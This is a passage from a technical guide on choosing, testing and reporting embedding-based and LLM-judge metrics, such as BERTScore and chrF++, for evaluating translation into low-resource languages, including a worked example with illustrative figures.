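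**Contrastive adaptation** improves whole-text vectors. Uemura and colleagues machine-translated English sentence pairs into nine African languages, discarded translations that SSA-COMET scored below 0.75, and trained multilingual E5 on the remaining examples, about 60,000 in total. The model's average score over 59 languages rose from 61.3 to 62.4. The following comparison on the nine languages shows the trade-off in setting the quality threshold.

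| Minimum SSA-COMET score | Examples kept | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | About 433,000 | 62.5 |
| 0.75 | About 60,000 | 63.2 |
| 0.80 | About 7,500 | 58.3 |

The original encoder averages about 60.8 on the same tasks, so training on the smallest and cleanest set made it worse. The successful version improved mostly at search and at judging whether sentences agree or contradict each other. Its sentence similarity score fell from 64.8 to 63.7, but the drop was not statistically significant.

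Any of these methods can change how similar the encoder's embeddings of unrelated texts are, and possibly which layer works best. An adapted encoder therefore needs a new BERTScore baseline and a new choice of layer, even if the original encoder had good defaults.

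## A procedure for choosing and testing an encoder

Coverage lists and benchmarks can rule out some encoders, but they can't show which of the rest will produce scores that agree with human ratings of a particular kind of text. Finding out requires testing them on that kind of text, and what to test depends on how the team will use the scores.

### Start with the use

A team that compares versions of one translation system needs a metric that ranks their average scores correctly. Random errors on individual outputs largely cancel in the average, and calibration across languages doesn't matter. Filtering individual outputs, for example to remove bad translations from training data, is harder because it requires good segment-level agreement with human ratings and one cutoff that works for every sentence. Comparing quality between languages requires scores calibrated across those languages.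 No choice of encoder guarantees this, so the project needs human ratings from the start.

chrF++ and ordinary BERTScore require reference translations. Without them, the options are a sentence encoder that can compare an output with its source (such as LaBSE), a reference-free trained metric (such as COMETKiwi), or a language-model judge. If none of these works in the language, paying good translators for a few hundred references may be the best use of the budget, because it makes reference-based metrics usable.

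The test data should match the language, script and domain of the outputs that users will get. Reading 100 real outputs is often enough to discover, for example, that a "Hindi" chatbot answers mostly in Latin letters. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* tested metrics on the output of the same six systems, with errors marked by the same annotators, in news and in two technical domains that were new to the metrics. Most of the metrics' apparent robustness to the new domains disappeared on closer analysis. A metric's agreement with annotators on news is therefore weak evidence that it will grade medical leaflets well.

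### Shortlist encoders and inspect their tokens

Three or four candidates are usually enough, including at least one broad encoder. Each should have been pretrained on text in the target language and script, and its license should allow the intended use. Every comparison should include chrF++ as a baseline.

The next step is to run each tokenizer on about 200 real sentences and on their English versions. High fertility or more than a few unknown tokens is a warning sign. Converting the tokens back into text and comparing the result with the original reveals deleted vowel signs and tone marks. A native speaker should look at some of the splits, because the average can look normal even when a tokenizer splits names badly.

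Salvin and Hingmire propose a more elaborate index that also needs no ratings. It divides tokens per word by how well a small language model predicts the text, both measured relative to English. They treat values of 3.0 or more as a warning. The index flagged at least 95% of the romanized segments in every language, and COMET did agree less with raters on romanized text. But in native script, Gujarati had the highest value (3.45) and Hindi the lowest (2.03), even though COMET agreed with raters better in Gujarati, so the index can't replace a test of the metric itself.

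### Test meaning without human ratings

A triple consists of a reference, a faithful paraphrase of it, and a fluent text with a changed meaning. A good metric gives the paraphrase a higher score than the altered text. This Swahili example shows all three texts.

| | Swahili | Meaning | Words shared with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference** | Daktari atakuja kesho | The doctor will come tomorrow | – |
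| **Paraphrase** | Tabibu atafika kesho | The physician will arrive tomorrow | 1 of 3 |
| **Altered text** | Daktari hatakuja kesho | The doctor will not come tomorrow | 2 of 3 |

*Sentence Smith* (2025), which describes a way to generate altered English sentences, defines triplet accuracy as the share of triples that an encoder gets right:

accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ [score(rᵢ, pᵢ) > score(rᵢ, aᵢ)]

Here, r is the reference, p is the paraphrase, and a is the altered text. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality is true and 0 otherwise.

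The altered text must share more words with the reference than the paraphrase does. If the paraphrase shared more, an encoder that had learned nothing about the language could pass by matching spelling. With triples like the one above, a metric that only matches spelling scores near 0, while random guessing scores 0.5. An encoder with an accuracy of 0.5 may therefore have learned something about meaning, but not enough to reliably outweigh the overlap in spelling.

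This design deliberately disadvantages chrF++. In real outputs, bad translations usually share fewer words with the reference than good ones do, so chrF++ can fail nearly every triple and still rank real outputs well. The test can be used to compare encoders, but only human ratings can show whether an encoder is better than chrF++.

### Write and check the triples

The test set should include several kinds of alteration. In all three of Michail and colleagues' datasets, encoders were more accurate on negations than on opposites, more general words (such as "bird" for "penguin") or changes to who did what to whom, so a set made only of negations would overstate an encoder's accuracy. Changed numbers, dates and names are worth adding if errors in them would matter to users. Calculating accuracy separately for each kind of change and then averaging the results keeps the most common kind from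 dominating the score.

Michail and colleagues used another model to filter out altered texts that still meant the same as the original. They checked 200 pairs per dataset by hand and found that 99% to 100% were valid and 96% to 98% were grammatical. But swapping roles sometimes produced nonsense, such as a sentence about a team forcing dark matter to darken. An encoder can reject nonsense without detecting the specific change in meaning, so the altered texts should be plausible.

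Few low-resource languages have a model that can do this checking reliably, so native speakers should write the triples or at least review them. *PTEB* (2025) tests encoders on paraphrases that a language model writes. People rated how close these were in meaning to the originals, and the average was 4.43 in Arabic but 3.34 in Hausa. If a Hausa "paraphrase" changes the meaning, the test penalizes an encoder for correctly giving it a low similarity score.

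### Add controls and an English version

Some further comparisons help to interpret the result. Each one puts another text in the place of the paraphrase.

| Text compared with the reference | What the score shows |
|---|---|
| The reference itself | Anything below the maximum score points to a software fault |
| An unrelated sentence of similar length | The baseline that paraphrases must clearly exceed |
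| The English source | A score close to the paraphrases' means the metric may reward untranslated text |
| The reference in the wrong script | A high score means the metric won't detect the wrong script; a low one means outputs and references must use the same script |

The test should include the same triples in English, and the encoder should use the same layer and settings for both languages. If an encoder gets 60% right in the target language and 90% in English, the weakness is probably specific to the target language. If it gets 62% in English, the triples may be too hard, or the encoder or layer may suit the task poorly.

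Triplet accuracy isn't enough for filtering. Suppose the paraphrases in two triples score 0.90 and 0.80, and their altered texts score 0.85 and 0.75. The encoder ranks both triples correctly, but no single cutoff separates the paraphrases from the altered texts. *Sentence Smith* also reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen altered text. Here, three of the four comparisons are correct, so the AUC is 0.75. Teams that need a cutoff should give the AUC more weight than triplet accuracy.

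### Check language and script before scoring

An embedding-based metric can give a high score to copied English or to text in the wrong script, so simpler checks should come first. A script check counts the letters in each output that belong to the expected Unicode script. It needs exceptions for names, quoted titles and legitimate accents, because otherwise a single foreign title can make a good answer fail. For example, Sharma and colleagues allowed letters such as *ā* and *ē* in romanized text.

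A language identifier can catch output in the wrong language, but it may confuse related languages or fail on romanized text. Running it on the references first shows how reliable it is. If it rejects 20% of them, it should only flag outputs for a person to check.

Comparing the output's words with those of the source catches copied text. Sharma and colleagues flagged answers that shared at least 90% of their words with the English source and found 51 from Qwen. Only 41 of these were failures, because some prompts asked for English, for example by requesting a grammar correction. They also flagged endless repetition when one token appeared at least 20 times in a row or a four-token phrase at least 50 times. Most teams will need to adjust these limits to the length of their outputs.

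Failed outputs must still count in a comparison of systems, but scoring them 0 has side effects. Suppose valid outputs have an average raw BERTScore of 0.88. If 1% of outputs fail, the zeros lower the average by about 0.009, more than four times Claude's lead of 0.002 over GPT-4o in Adjovi and colleagues' Hausa test. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.80 turns 0.88 into 0.40 and the lead of 0.002 into 0.010, but the same failures, still scored 0, lower the rescaled average by only 0.004, so rescaling could change which system wins. Reporting the failure rate separately from the average of the valid outputs is clearer.

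### Test against human ratings

To test a metric against human judgments, a team needs outputs from several systems, including weak ones. Adjovi and colleagues left Qwen out of their human evaluation, which saved the raters' time but meant the study couldn't detect a metric that wrongly gave a good system low scores. Every such test should hide the systems' names and shuffle their outputs, as theirs did.

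Lavie and colleagues describe how WMT saves effort by rating only the half of the source texts whose translations differ most between systems, as measured by chrF. Near-identical translations are of little use for testing a metric. This selection could slightly favor chrF, because it picks texts where chrF has differences to detect. A small project can avoid this bias by choosing source texts at random.

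At least two native speakers should rate each output independently, in the script that users will see. Having every rater score the same small set of outputs shows whether some raters are much stricter than others. Two people working at the speed of Zouhar and colleagues' professional raters would need about nine hours combined for 300 outputs.

The next step is to calculate each metric's agreement with the average human rating, separately for each script. To judge whether one metric is really better than another, the team can use a paired bootstrap:

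1. Draw source sentences at random, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. Calculate both metrics' agreement on that sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Using the same sample for both metrics cancels some of the noise, since the same hard sentences affect both. The procedure draws source sentences rather than individual outputs, because translations of the same sentence aren't independent evidence.

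Choosing a layer requires data separate from the test set. An encoder with 24 layers amounts to 24 candidate metrics, and the one that scores best on a small test often does so by chance. Suppose every layer has a true accuracy of 0.75 on triples. On 80 triples, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/80), or about 0.048. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 24 would score about 0.84 on average. Real layers resemble one another, so the exaggeration is smaller, but it still favors encoders with more layers.

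### A worked case

Suppose a team is improving a system that translates health advice from English into a low-resource language. About half of the system's readers use the native script and half use Latin letters. The team wants to know whether each new version is better than the last, and it has good reference translations in both scripts. All figures in this example are illustrative.

The shortlisted metrics are BERTScore with a broad encoder, BERTScore with a regional encoder, and chrF++. Neither encoder's tokenizer produces unknown tokens. The broad encoder uses 2.9 tokens per word in native script, and the regional one uses 1.8. Both use about 2.5 in Latin letters.

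Native speakers write 200 triples, 100 in each script. The team uses 80 to choose a layer for each encoder and the other 120 for the test. The table shows how many of the 60 test triples per script each metric gets right, along with the results for 60 English versions.

| | Native script | Latin letters | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad encoder** | 41 | 31 | 52 |
| **Regional encoder** | 49 | 34 | 50 |
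| **chrF++** | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The low chrF++ scores confirm that matching spelling doesn't help. Both encoders do well in English, so the triples aren't too hard. In Latin letters, both score close to 50%, so neither deserves much confidence.

In native script, the regional encoder alone is right on 11 triples and the broad encoder alone on 3. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. In Latin letters, the split is 10 to 7, and one at least that uneven would happen about 63% of the time. This is some evidence that the regional encoder is better in native script, but little evidence that either is better in Latin letters.

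The team then has two native speakers rate 300 outputs, which are translations of 30 source sentences by five systems into each script. The five translations of a sentence in one script form ten pairs, which gives 300 pairs per script. The next table shows the share of pairs that each metric orders as the raters do. The last row gives the difference and its 95% bootstrap interval.

| | Native script | Latin letters |
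|---|---|---|
| **chrF++** | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| **Broad encoder** | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| **Regional encoder** | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| **Regional encoder minus chrF++** | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |

For native-script output, the team chooses the regional encoder and reports chrF++ alongside its scores. If the two metrics rank the versions differently, the raters compare a sample. For output in Latin letters, the team uses chrF++ only to catch large drops in quality, and people decide whether to release a new version. The team could also test whether converting the Latin-letter output to native script helps.

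Choosing the regional encoder for native script is reasonable but not certain to be right. The interval includes zero, although the regional encoder beats chrF++ in about 95% of the bootstrap samples. The triples support the regional encoder over the broad one but add no evidence against chrF++. If the regional encoder is no better than chrF++, the team loses little, because it still reports chrF++ and checks disagreements.

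If the true advantage is 0.06, the team would need to expand the ratings to about 84 source sentences, or 420 native-script outputs, to have an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero. That interval would account only for uncertainty from the choice of sentences, so the result could still change with other raters, systems or topics.

The five systems also provide only a weak test of how well a metric ranks versions, which is what the team needs it to do. If the regional encoder orders nine of the ten pairs of systems as the raters do and chrF++ orders eight, the difference is a single pair. The team should therefore keep the ratings of each new version and repeat the test as ratings accumulate.

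### Language-model judges

A team can also ask a general-purpose language model to grade the outputs. The model doesn't need a reference and can assess qualities that BERTScore handles poorly, such as coherence. However, its agreement with human ratings varies widely, and researchers often don't check that agreement in the languages where they use the model.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language, though some did so only in English. For example, one paper used a judge on dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, including three that graded low-resource languages. Fifteen used judges from a single model family.

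*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tests four open-weight models with nine prompting methods in 27 languages. It compares some of the scores with human ratings of about 12,600 translations, nearly all into African languages. The table gives Spearman correlations for four of the methods.

| Prompt | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
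|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assign the role of an expert evaluator** | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
| **Instructions in English** | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| **Instructions in the target language** | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| **Translate the output into English first** | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge matters more than the prompt. Across all tasks, the judge explains 8.7% of the variation in scores and the prompting method 1.2%, but for translation alone, the figures are 0.6% and 0.7%. These percentages also measure variation in scores, not agreement with human ratings, for which the prompt can matter more. Aya's agreement ranges from 0.219 to 0.404 depending on the prompt, while the four judges differ by only 0.057 when each is given the role of an expert.

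Instructions in the target language helped Gemma and hurt Aya. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so poor wording may explain part of Aya's result. Translating the output into English before judging it was the worst method for the other three judges, probably because translation hides errors or adds new ones.

These correlations pool all the languages, so they don't show how well a judge works in any single one. Li and colleagues' test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro beat chrF++ on average, measured correlations within single African languages, so its results aren't comparable with these. All four judges are old, and current frontier models may do much better.

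A newer model can still badly misjudge text in some languages. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 grade romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada answers. Its scores differed from native speakers' by about 4 points out of 12 on average, and it gave 10.4 to one answer that a native speaker gave 3. The sample had a high share of failures, so the typical difference may be smaller. But the raters had the model's scores as a calibration aid, which could have drawn their own scores closer to the model's.

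Giving a judge references can improve its accuracy considerably. The plainly prompted models that did poorly on single segments at WMT25 had no references, while chrF and BERTScore had them. TASER, a judge based on OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, had a segment-level accuracy of 0.499 without references and 0.549 with them, close to chrF's 0.554. With references, TASER scored 0.846 for ranking systems, compared with 0.789 for chrF.

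Small models may also be good enough judges for some uses. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) had open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters produce a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation in one step. These models ranked systems better than traditional neural metrics. WMT's 2026 findings paper, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". Plain prompts to small models worked less well at WMT25, where the 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse scored only 0.576 for ranking systems.

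A language-model judge should pass the same test against native raters that an encoder does. After that, the model version, prompt and instruction language must stay fixed. Switching from a plain English prompt to one in the target language raised the average score Gemma gave to identical texts by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya's by 0.32. Part of Gemma's increase is explained by its unusually low scores with the plain English prompt. A judge from a different model family than the systems under test is also safer, since models tend to score their own output higher.

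### Which method to prefer

The evidence supports the following starting points, subject to a test on the project's own outputs.

| Method | When to prefer it |
|---|---|
| **Single-language encoder** | The project covers one language in one script, and the encoder learned from plenty of such text |
| **Regional encoder** | Its pretraining data includes much more of the language than a broad encoder's does |
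| **Broad encoder** | Outputs mix languages, or no narrower encoder covers the language |
| **Trained metric** | Its encoder covers the language and script well, and ideally its training included ratings for that language |
| **chrF++** | No encoder covers the language, or none clearly beats chrF++ on rated outputs |
| **Language-model judge** | The judge agrees with native raters, and the team needs to rank systems or assess qualities that a reference can't capture |
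| **People** | Errors could cause harm, the comparison is between languages, or good metrics disagree |

When an encoder and chrF++ do equally well, chrF++ is the better choice because it takes little compute, is easy to reproduce and doesn't depend on an encoder. WMT fell back on it for Bhojpuri and Maasai in 2025. But chrF++ needs a good reference and fairly consistent spelling, so for informally typed text, a tie may only mean that neither works.

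A team without raters can use the triple test to choose an encoder, then report the encoder's scores alongside chrF++. If both metrics score the same system higher by a wide margin, that system is probably better. If they rank the systems differently, the team doesn't know which is better and should say so.

### What to publish

A score is hard to interpret or reproduce without the settings behind it. Salvin and Hingmire recommend naming the tokenizer as well as the encoder. The code that the bert-score package prints omits the script, the failed outputs and the evidence that the metric works. A full report for the native-script half of the worked case could look like this.

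| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| **Metric** | BERTScore F1, without rarity weighting |
| **Encoder** | Regional encoder, version 2.1, with a link to the exact files |
| **Layer** | 8 of 12, chosen on 80 separate triples |
| **Tokenizer** | SentencePiece; keeps capitals and vowel signs |
| **Rescaling** | Baseline of 0.74, from random pairs of native-script health texts |
| **Script** | Native script for outputs and references; no conversion |
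| **Failed outputs** | 14 of 1,000 (9 in English, 5 in mixed scripts); not in the average |
| **Agreement with raters** | 0.68 of pairs, 0.06 above chrF++ (−0.01 to 0.13); 30 source sentences, two raters |

The surface metric needs the same care. Lavie and colleagues publish the signature that the SacreBLEU package prints for chrF. The signature lists the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the length of the character sequences, the software version, and whether the metric compares words. Changing that last setting from 0 to 2 turns chrF into chrF++, so the two are easy to confuse when only the name is reported.

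For a language-model judge, the report should give the exact model version, the date, the full prompt and its language, and whether the judge received references or rated examples. Publishing the outputs with their individual scores and ratings lets others test a new encoder on the same data without paying for new ratings.
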